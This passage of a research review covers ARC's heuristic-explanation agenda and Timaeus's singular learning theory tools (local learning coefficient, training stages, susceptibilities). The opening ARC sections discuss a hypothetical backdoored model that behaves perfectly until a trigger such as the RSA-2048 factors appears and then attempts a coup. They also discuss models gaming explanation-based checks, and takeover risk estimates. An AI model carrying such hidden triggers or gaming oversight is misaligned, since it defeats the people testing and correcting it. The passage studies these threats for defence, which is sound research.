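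Correlations in the world also make it hard to estimate how often a model will be dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If the same prompts tend to have all three properties, multiplying the properties' frequencies gives far too low an estimate. The correlation comes from how people write, and it may not appear anywhere in the model.

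ARC replied that an estimator only needs to capture what the model knows, so if the weights represent the connection, the explanation should include it. Matolcsi found this reasonable but noted that it means giving up on measuring how often ordinary, unplanned misbehaviour will occur. After a year of trying, he also could not work out what "what the model knows" meant.

Developers could still use an inaccurate estimate as a training signal. One program would search for input distributions with a high estimated chance of catastrophe, and training would lower the estimate on each. Matolcsi liked a simpler form of this idea, but Christiano himself had described a hard case for it. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors and then attempt a coup. It could check the factors by multiplying them,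 so testers could not fool it with false ones.

A random 1,024-bit number has about a 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe rate would therefore be almost exactly zero, and removing the trigger would lower it by far too little for training to respond. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods. Hilton counted estimates "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections, again offering no answer beyond Christiano's optimism.

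Christiano's newer idea of asking about a particular incident might help here. An estimator that ran on each input in deployment would not need to foresee the factors, because it could process them as they arrived. It could then detect the start of the coup, but training would not have removed the plan, so detection would help only if someone could still act on it. ARC has no estimator that can detect this kind of behavior in a trained language model.

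### What would count as aligned

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that even a complete explanation of a model would leave out whether its actions are aligned, which is the most important thing. That depends on what people meant, what they were mistaken about, and who else the actions affect. For example, whether an employee who departs from a manager's literal request is showing good judgement or disobeying may depend on facts outside the employee's head. Likewise, a model's weights don't determine which of its computations serve people well. The commenter accepted that mechanistic analysis could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system carried out an irreversible action without confirmation.

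ARC's researchers largely accept that this part of the work is missing, and Winer calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI would also have to make things better by that later judgement without steering it, which Winer considers an unsolved technical problem. He thinks it will be years before ARC can test techniques for solving it.

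Christiano plans to work on it in stages. For now ARC studies computations, where every question has an exact meaning. Later it would move to things people can observe, and finally to things like the diamond, for which nobody has a good definition. This approach could be enough to recognise a takeover, since people would usually agree that one had happened. But it doesn't settle disputes about what a user wanted, such as the commenter's employee example.

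Another commenter asked why a model wouldn't learn to game the explanations as it might game behavioural tests. Christiano answered that a model can control its behaviour in training to look like a good model, but a loss based on its mechanisms could penalise the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. He said ARC would still have to check its methods against a model that was trying to get a low loss in order to take over.

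### A smaller goal

Hilton's strongest argument for ARC doesn't depend on the full plan. He wants a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks, and he thinks it would probably be useful for something, for much the same reason that a complete account of how a network works would be. On this view, anomaly detection and rare-failure estimates help refine the research, and ARC can revise these applications.

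Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting, but asked for a use that would avoid the problem of brute facts. After consulting others, Hilton said Matolcsi was basically right. The only candidate they had found was estimating a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Models that pose a real danger learn from real data rather than formally defined inputs. Hilton still preferred to develop a notion of explanation first, because that would make the question of brute facts more concrete, but he now saw some value in working on both at once.

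Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's researchers will stumble on a useful practical technique while pursuing their larger plan. He also thinks they deserve credit for having a plan at all.

### Two bets and a deadline

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the agenda to two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which extends the no-coincidence principle to all computation. He thinks this is very likely, even for trained networks.

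Matolcsi raises the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case for ARC. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to maintain either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

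Christiano's riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them the same way. Gradient descent now finds far more complex patterns, and ARC hopes that it could find their explanations with a similar amount of compute. An explanation that took a thousand times as much compute to find as the model itself would be no use to a developer. Christiano puts the chance of success at "less than 50-50". He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, but he is extrapolating from it to networks with trillions of weights.

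His odds for the whole plan are lower still. In 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. In 2025 Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious agenda working at about 0%, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. He admitted that his estimate might sound overconfident, but wrote that with stakes this high, he would have stayed if he had thought the chance was any higher.

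Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this exceptional for a small group. The estimate rests on his own judgement at every step, and his post is also a recruitment notice. He concedes one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, that existing methods may well be sound in principle and the greater need may be to put much more effort into applying them.

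He thinks ARC's technical bet is now specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He says that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a "huge milestone", and that ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training. Matolcsi set a similar test in 2025. He wrote that a method that could explain several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks would surprise him and give him hope for the harder cases.

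## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

ARC's estimators approximate a network's average behaviour from its weights. Researchers at Timaeus instead measure how far the weights can move before the loss rises. They use singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

### Why many settings compute the same function

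Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁵⁰⁷ orderings. Some continuous changes also preserve the output. If the weights going into a ReLU neuron double and the weights coming out of it halve, the next layer receives the same input, and any other positive factor works too. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

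Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the parameters, has no direction of zero sensitivity. The loss near the best setting is then shaped like a bowl, and as data accumulate, the distribution of plausible settings approaches a bell curve that narrows around the best one. The usual measure of the model's complexity is d/2, where d is the number of parameters.

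Neural networks break both conditions. One example is a model that multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, when the right output is always 0. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is (uv)². The error is zero whenever u = 0 or v = 0, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. A bell curve can't describe a cross, and counting two parameters overstates how complex the solution is. The centre of the cross is a singularity, and Watanabe's theory uses the geometry around such points to describe how a model learns.

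### Measuring complexity by volume

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts Watanabe's measure of complexity to apply to a single solution. The paper passed peer review at the 2025 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS).

They start from a setting w* where the loss is at a local minimum. V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks according to a law that Watanabe discovered:

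V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the weights takes λ more bits.

The formula can be checked by hand on small cases. In the last row, u and v each run from −1 to 1.

| Loss | Size of the region with loss below ε | Size at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
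|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| (uv)² | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

With w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. With w⁴, the loss is flatter near zero, so more values of w keep it below ε and λ is lower. The last two rows both have two weights, but far more settings keep the loss below ε for the cross than for the bowl. The cross's logarithmic factor comes from its long, thin arms, where one weight can be large as long as the other is tiny. When ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the cross's area shrinks about 7-fold, while ε^(1/2) alone shrinks 10-fold.

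For a sum of separate terms, the contributions to λ add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. For a product of even powers, λ is the smallest value that any factor would give alone, and m is the number of factors that tie for smallest. Real losses rarely have these simple forms. Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can turn them into products of this kind, but finding the coordinates is hard.

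The LLC depends on how fast the low-loss region shrinks as ε falls, not on how steep the valley is. For a loss of 100w², the region at ε = 0.0001 is a tenth as wide as for w², but λ is 1/2 for both because the regions shrink at the same rate. This is useful for neural networks because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the steepness of the loss without changing what the network does. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

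### The free energy formula

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The learner starts with a prior distribution φ(w). After n examples, the probability of each setting is proportional to e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w), where Lₙ(w) is its average loss on those examples. This new distribution is the posterior. The free energy of a region W is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it:

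F = −log ∫_W e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

A region with a lower free energy has a higher probability. For a small region around a local minimum w*, Watanabe's formula is:

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. There is a rough argument for the second term. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral because of the exponential. The rest fill a volume of about V(1/n), or n^(−λ). The integral is therefore about e^(−nLₙ(w*)) · n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the formula.

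The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards simplicity. The first grows in proportion to n and the second much more slowly, so a Bayesian learner favours a simple solution when it has little data and moves to a more accurate one as it gets more. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and an LLC of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
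|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 355 | A |
| 10,000 | 292 | 561 | A |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,576 | B |

They are equal when the extra accuracy of B pays for its extra complexity:

n / log n = (50 − 10) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 4,000

This gives n ≈ 43,000. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 40,000 examples A is about 20 billion times as probable as B, and at 45,000 B is about 2 billion times as probable as A. SLT researchers call this kind of switch a Bayesian phase transition. The terms left out of the formula could change where the switch happens, and a different prior could delay it or remove it.

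"Simple" here means easy for a particular network to represent, which may differ from what people find simple. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ copies its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Copying is a much simpler task, but its coefficient is 1/2 and the lookup table's is only 1/16, so the table counts as simpler for this model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think the LLC may reflect something less dependent on the model in real neural networks, but they haven't shown this.

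The formula also depends on technical conditions. One holds automatically if some setting of the network's parameters exactly matches the true source of the data, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

The most important limitation is that Watanabe proved a theorem about Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, and its probability can jump between distant regions as data arrive. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights, which depends on the step size and the order of the batches. Nobody has established how the two are related for large networks. An earlier study of very small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, provides encouraging evidence. It found rapid transitions between ways of encoding the data under both Bayesian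 learning and gradient descent, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. For larger networks, Timaeus's researchers use the theory to make predictions and test them by experiment.

### How the estimator works

Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient of only a few kinds of network, so Lau and colleagues designed a four-step method to estimate it.

1. **Rearrange the formula.** If F were known, λ would be roughly (F − nLₙ(w*)) / log n. But F is an integral over as many dimensions as there are weights, which nobody can calculate directly.
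2. **Stay near the solution.** Lau and colleagues add a term that pulls settings back towards w*. The farther a setting is from w*, the lower its probability, and a number γ controls the strength of the pull.
3. **Flatten the posterior.** They multiply the loss term by β = 1/log n, which spreads the probability over more settings. Watanabe had proved that the average of nLₙ(w) under such a flattened posterior matches the free energy up to smaller terms.
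4. **Sample.** They draw settings from this distribution and average their losses.

The estimate is:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

If the loss is w² and there is no pull toward the starting point, the average of w² over the flattened posterior is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so if the sampled losses average 0.01 above the loss at the starting point, the estimate is about 720.

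The sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with random noise added. The sampler starts at w* and repeats the update:

w ← w + (h/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_batch(w)] + noise

The step size is h, and the noise is normally distributed with variance h. The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the pull draws them back to w*, and the noise moves them randomly. Because the sampler uses a small batch of data each time, one update takes about as much compute as one training step.

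There is a gap in the theory behind step 2. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, for a suitable γ, the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged, but they have not proved it. The results also depend on several settings:

- **Step size.** If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable and can give an estimate that is too high, or no number at all. Lau and colleagues recommend tuning it with a test of numerical error borrowed from an older sampling method.
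- **Number of steps.** The loss rises as the sampler leaves w* and then levels off. Only the samples after that point are useful. In their tests, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90%.
- **Strength of the pull.** With a weak pull, the sampler may wander off to a better solution, which can even make the estimate negative. A strong pull drowns out the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which also tracks the LLC in training, describes the aim as covering the whole minimum without including its neighbours.
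- **Temperature.** According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ gives a more local estimate with less systematic error, but the sampler moves less and its results are noisier.

Researchers still choose these settings largely by trial and error. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes calibrating the sampler on single attention heads, then scaling the settings by hand for larger parts. The step size for a full model was one-fifth of that for a single head, and the pull was about eight times stronger. Estimates made with different settings may not be comparable, so Lau and colleagues kept them fixed within each set of comparisons.

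### Checks on networks with known answers

The best test cases are deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. The smallest example is the model that multiplies x by u and then by v. Any deep linear network computes the same function as a single table of weights, but that table can be split into layers in many ways. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficients of these networks.

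Lau and colleagues generated several hundred random deep linear networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, and compared their estimates of the coefficient with the values from Aoyagi's formula. The estimates were close to the true values across the whole range, including when the starting point was a solution found by training, but networks of different sizes needed different sampler settings. The formula gives the lowest coefficient among a network's best solutions. Lau and colleagues couldn't be certain that the solutions they picked had that coefficient, though they expected little difference.

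The sampler's estimates are harder to check on networks with activation functions. Furman and Lau (2024) found in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that on small ReLU networks the sampler agreed almost exactly with an older method that uses the full dataset at every step. This shows that small batches do little harm there, but it doesn't confirm that the values are correct, because the older method also only estimates them.

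Deep linear networks may also be too easy a test. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that they lack some kinds of degeneracy found in other networks, so success on them may not carry over. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes the coefficient exactly for some very small networks with polynomial activation functions. The sampler in Timaeus's devinterp software underestimated it in every case. For one family of these networks, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five. Careful tuning for each network might have reduced the errors, but nobody can tell whether tuning has worked when the true coefficient is unknown.

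Lau and colleagues therefore rely on comparing LLC estimates between realistic networks. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs while varying one training setting at a time. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries each step partly in the direction of earlier ones) all led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Training loss had fallen to zero in most of these runs, so the LLC showed differences between the networks that the loss did not, even though its absolute values were uncertain.

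### Stages in the training of two transformers

Timaeus uses the LLC mainly for developmental interpretability, which means studying networks by detecting the stages in which their structure forms during training. Its main early study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024), estimated the LLC of two small transformers at many points in training. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, appears to have accepted the paper.

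One transformer was the language model mentioned earlier, with about 3 million weights. Its two layers had only attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve small regression problems. Each input was a series of examples (x, y), in which y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus some noise. The weights of the sum changed from one series to the next, so the model had to work them out from the examples. Learning from the input without changing the network's own weights is called in-context learning.

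Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. They used the plateaus as boundaries between stages, because a plateau might mark a time when the network had settled near one solution. This gave five stages for each model. They looked for changes inside the models and in their behaviour only after setting these boundaries.

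| Language model, training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows each single token |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two heads in the first layer came to focus on the previous token; the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two induction heads formed in the second layer, and in-context learning appeared |
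| After 17,000 | No significant change |

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head finds the token that followed "Harry" the first time and predicts "Potter". It relies on previous-token heads in the layer below, which record at each position the token that came just before. Together they form an induction circuit, which earlier researchers had described. Hoogland and colleagues found that the language model learned simpler methods first, and that the heads that would form the circuit started to connect before the model's outputs showed any change.

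| Regression model, training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | It learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, which is zero |
| 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero; the LLC fell |
| 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers; the LLC fell further |
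| After 320,000 | No significant change |

In most of the stages, then, the LLC picked out a period of recognisable change without researchers having to specify in advance what to look for. The Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss, didn't show clear boundaries between stages in the regression model. New copies trained from different random starting points went through similar stages. This is good evidence that the LLC tracks something real in these two models.

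This work is weaker evidence for the theory behind the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they had set the boundaries between training stages, and a broad search is likely to find some change in most long stretches of training. They describe the link between the LLC and structure as preliminary and call for work on whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the LLC is defined only at a minimum. The estimates were stable when the pull toward the current weights was strong enough, but they could still be inaccurate.

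The stages in which the LLC fell are a puzzle. In the standard example of a Bayesian transition, like the one from A to B above, the LLC rises. By Watanabe's formula, a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but there is no full theory of when this should happen. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall in the regression model came from normalisation weights going to zero, because the output then no longer depended on many other weights. They don't know why the LLC fell in the language model.

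### One attention head at a time

An LLC for a whole network can show that something has changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues calculated the coefficient for individual parts of the network. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025.

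Timaeus researchers refined the local learning coefficient (LLC) in two ways. The weight-refined version holds every weight fixed except those of one attention head, and measures how fast the volume of good settings for that head shrinks. The data-refined version measures the loss on a different kind of text from the training data, such as computer code. Both use the same sampler, and combining them gives an estimate of how much a particular head matters for a particular kind of text.

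Wang and colleagues studied the same two-layer language model. The curves for different heads looked alike early in training and later separated. Clustering the curves by shape produced groups that matched a classification of the heads by behaviour, for example as previous-token heads or induction heads. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as continuing a repeated pattern. Those with high coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to describe what a head does.

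At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialised in code patterns. They tested this by disabling each head and finding which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and other symbols. This is stronger support than a match found afterwards, because the measurement came first and a different method confirmed the prediction.

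Wang and colleagues again used the data-refined local learning coefficient to look for cooperation between layers. They measured the two-layer model's heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simpler multigrams. From the third stage on, these coefficients fell relative to those for ordinary text, even in first-layer heads that still mainly predicted multigrams. They suspected that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to support heads in the second layer.

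Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a second-layer head that matches brackets. They replaced only the input it received from the first-layer multigram heads and measured the loss on made-up sentences with brackets. With nested brackets, the replacement started to raise the loss at about the time they expected the change of role. With single pairs of brackets, it had only a small effect by the end of training. They call this cooperation between the two layers the multigram circuit, and believe that nobody had identified it before.

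These results come from one small architecture without the MLP layers that commercial language models contain. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the estimates are accurate in transformers, but they have reason to think the order is right, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher coefficient. Several of their findings depend only on the order. They also say they needed each head's values throughout training to group the heads confidently, and could not have done so from the final values alone.

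Refining the LLC by data was a step towards susceptibilities, which measure how strongly one part of a network responds to a small change in the data.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

The work described so far covers networks that learn from examples with right answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where a network receives only a score. The paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed.

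They replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average score and the agent's own. A complication is that the agent's data depend on its behaviour. Episodes collected by an earlier version of the agent don't directly show how a new version would score. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting the episodes as in importance sampling, the method that Wu and Hilton used for rare outputs:

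Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_{wᵢ}(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is an episode, wᵢ stands for the weights of the version that collected it, g(τᵢ) is its regret, and q_w(τᵢ) is the probability that an agent with weights w would produce it. The learner gives each setting a probability proportional to e^(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w). Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy then follows the familiar formula, with regret in place of loss:

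F ≈ nGₙ(w*) + λ log n

The proof requires that no possible episode has negative regret. This holds if the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can represent a perfect strategy. For local minima that aren't the best solution overall, another condition must be checked separately. The early, imperfect strategies that the theory is meant to explain are minima of this kind.

The formula predicts that an agent will begin with simple, high-regret strategies and move in jumps to complex, low-regret ones. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a network that moves a mouse around an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. The reward is 1, reduced for each extra move the mouse takes. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They varied how much each extra move reduces the reward and how often the cheese appears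 in the top-left corner instead of a random place.

In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the episodes. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it took a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell and the LLC rose, both quickly, as the formula predicts. Elliott and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases". Across 25 runs from different random starting points, the LLC in the first stage was about 28, with a spread of about 6.

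Training also produced an intermediate strategy in which the mouse moves up or left towards the corner, wherever the cheese is. This agent does well whenever the cheese is in the corner, so you can't tell from its score there what it has learned to seek. This is a small, harmless version of the alignment problem in which two different models look the same during training. Singular learning theory offers a reason why learning might stay at such a strategy for a while. If the agent rarely sees cheese elsewhere, the strategy adds little regret, and it takes many more episodes before the lower regret of a more complex strategy outweighs its added complexity.

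In every run, the LLC departed from the staircase pattern during the last stage, gradually falling although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network finding a different way to represent the same strategy. As in the earlier transformer study, they use a theorem about Bayesian learning to predict what gradient descent will do, and they describe the exact relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as an open problem.

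## Measuring how a network's parts respond to data

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights, but it doesn't show which data are responsible. Timaeus's newer tools are meant to identify those data. Researchers work out how each part of the network would respond if one kind of text were slightly more common in the training data, and call the size of the response a susceptibility. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field.

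### How to calculate a susceptibility

*Structural Inference* (2025), by Garrett Baker and colleagues, introduced the measure. The calculation uses the same kind of distribution as the LLC estimator, which favours settings of the weights that have a low loss and lie close to the trained solution. The researchers choose a quantity φ that depends on the weights. For an attention head, φ is the rise in loss when that head's weights move and all the others stay fixed. Its average over the distribution, ⟨φ⟩, shows how much slack the head has. If a small share h of the training data gives way to some other data, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes:

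χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

As before, nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss. Sampling again for every possible change in the data would be very slow, but a standard result from statistical physics gives the same number from one set of samples:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here ℓ is the loss on the new data and L is the loss on the original mixture. Suppose φ tends to be high at settings where the loss on the new data is unusually high. Adding the new data makes those settings less probable, so the average of φ falls and χ is negative.

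A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Half the training examples are of type A, with loss u², and half are of type B, with loss v². The average loss is L = ½u² + ½v². With nβ = 100, u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.01. For the part of the model consisting of u alone, φ = ½u². The variance of u² is 2 · 0.01², so the susceptibility of u to type A is:

χ = −Cov[½u², ½u² − ½v²] = −¼ · Var(u²) = −0.00005

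The susceptibility of u to type B is +0.00005. A larger share of type A examples constrains u more tightly, and a larger share of type B means a smaller share of type A.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If type A examples replace a tenth of the data, it predicts that ⟨φ⟩ will fall by nβ · 0.00005 · 0.1 = 0.0005, which is about 10% more than the actual fall from 0.005 to 0.00455. If they replace all the data, it predicts a fall of 0.005, twice the true figure.

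The definition works for any function of the weights and any kind of data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies it to data other than language.

### The first study

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer language model with 3 million weights that Timaeus had already studied with the LLC. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities. They arranged these in a table and looked for the combinations of tokens and heads that accounted for most of the variation.

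The second strongest combination linked repeated phrases, as opposed to word endings, with the induction circuit, as opposed to the rest of the model. The induction circuit consists of the heads that continue a phrase the model has already seen. Earlier research had identified this circuit, so the result was a check on the method rather than a discovery.

Susceptibilities also change during training. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Spectroscopy* that, in a later Timaeus study of the same model, the susceptibilities for a given pattern, such as repeated phrases or brackets, started small and grew quickly as the model developed. This links the stages that Timaeus identified using the LLC to particular kinds of text.

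### Sorting tokens by the response they cause

Gordon and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading peer-reviewed conference, accepted it. They studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights from a family of open models of many sizes. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and calculated how every attention head responds to each token.

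They then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar responses and searched for groups with few links to the outside. They measured this with conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. Conductance is about 1 for a random group and lower for a real cluster. Each time the program found a group, it removed those tokens and searched again. It ended with 510 clusters.

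The clusters group tokens by function more than by spelling. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket in f(x) is separate from the one in a list item such as (a). The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they come after a subject. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

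Gordon and colleagues also offer a theory of why clusters form. A token follows its context for reasons that depend on patterns in the language, and the response to the token is a weighted sum of the network's responses to those patterns:

response to a token = Σ (how far pattern k explains the token) · (response to pattern k) − a constant

Two tokens that appear for similar reasons should therefore get similar responses, and tokens should separate only along patterns the network has learned. The theory is hard to test on real text because calculating the patterns exactly would require knowing the true probability of every continuation in the language. It is still a hypothesis that a given cluster reflects one dominant pattern.

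A comparison with sparse autoencoders gives the clusters some independent support. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a matching feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure. Each token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates several features, so a token's cluster and a given feature can reflect different patterns.

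To see whether the clusters depended on the small model, Gordon and colleagues measured the conductance of the same groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. It stayed well below 1 in all of them. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. This may be because sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows, or because larger models respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the groups. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated the method at the scale of leading commercial models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes separate work at about the size of the largest model they tested.

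### Bayesian influence functions

A susceptibility is closely related to an influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. The classical version asks how far the best setting of the weights would move. If φ is a behaviour, such as the loss on a test question, and ℓₘ is the loss on training example m:

classical influence = −(1/n) · ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

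H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures of the loss. The formula in effect divides by the curvature, so it fails in directions where the loss is flat, and neural networks have many of these. The Hessian of a model with a million weights also has a trillion entries, so researchers who use the formula on language models have to approximate it.

The Bayesian version, which Kreer and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2025, asks how the average of φ over nearby settings would change:

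Bayesian influence = −β · Cov[φ, ℓₘ]

The covariance formula needs no Hessian, only samples of the kind that the LLC estimator uses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) traces it to statistical work from 1996. When the loss is shaped like a bowl, the distribution of weights is close to a bell curve with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ), and this formula gives the same answer as the classical one. The two differ when the loss has zero curvature at its minimum. For example, suppose the loss is w⁴, φ is the weight w itself, and the loss on example m rises one-for-one with w. The classical formula is then undefined, but the covariance is about 0.034 when nβ = 100.

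Unlike an influence function, a susceptibility keeps the total weight of the examples constant, so raising the weight of one lowers the weight of all the others. This is why L appears in its formula. Researchers usually apply influence functions to a model's predictions, whereas Timaeus has mostly applied susceptibilities to parts of the model.

The Bayesian version avoids the Hessian but depends on a sampler. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good theoretical control over how closely the samples match the intended distribution.

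### Choosing data to get a wanted structure

If a susceptibility predicts the effect of a change in the data, the calculation can also run backwards, from a desired effect to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, named this approach and tested it on small models. ICML accepted this paper too. If dμ is a list of wanted changes in the averages of several quantities, and χ is the table of susceptibilities, the change to make in the data is:

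dq = (1/nβ) · χ† dμ

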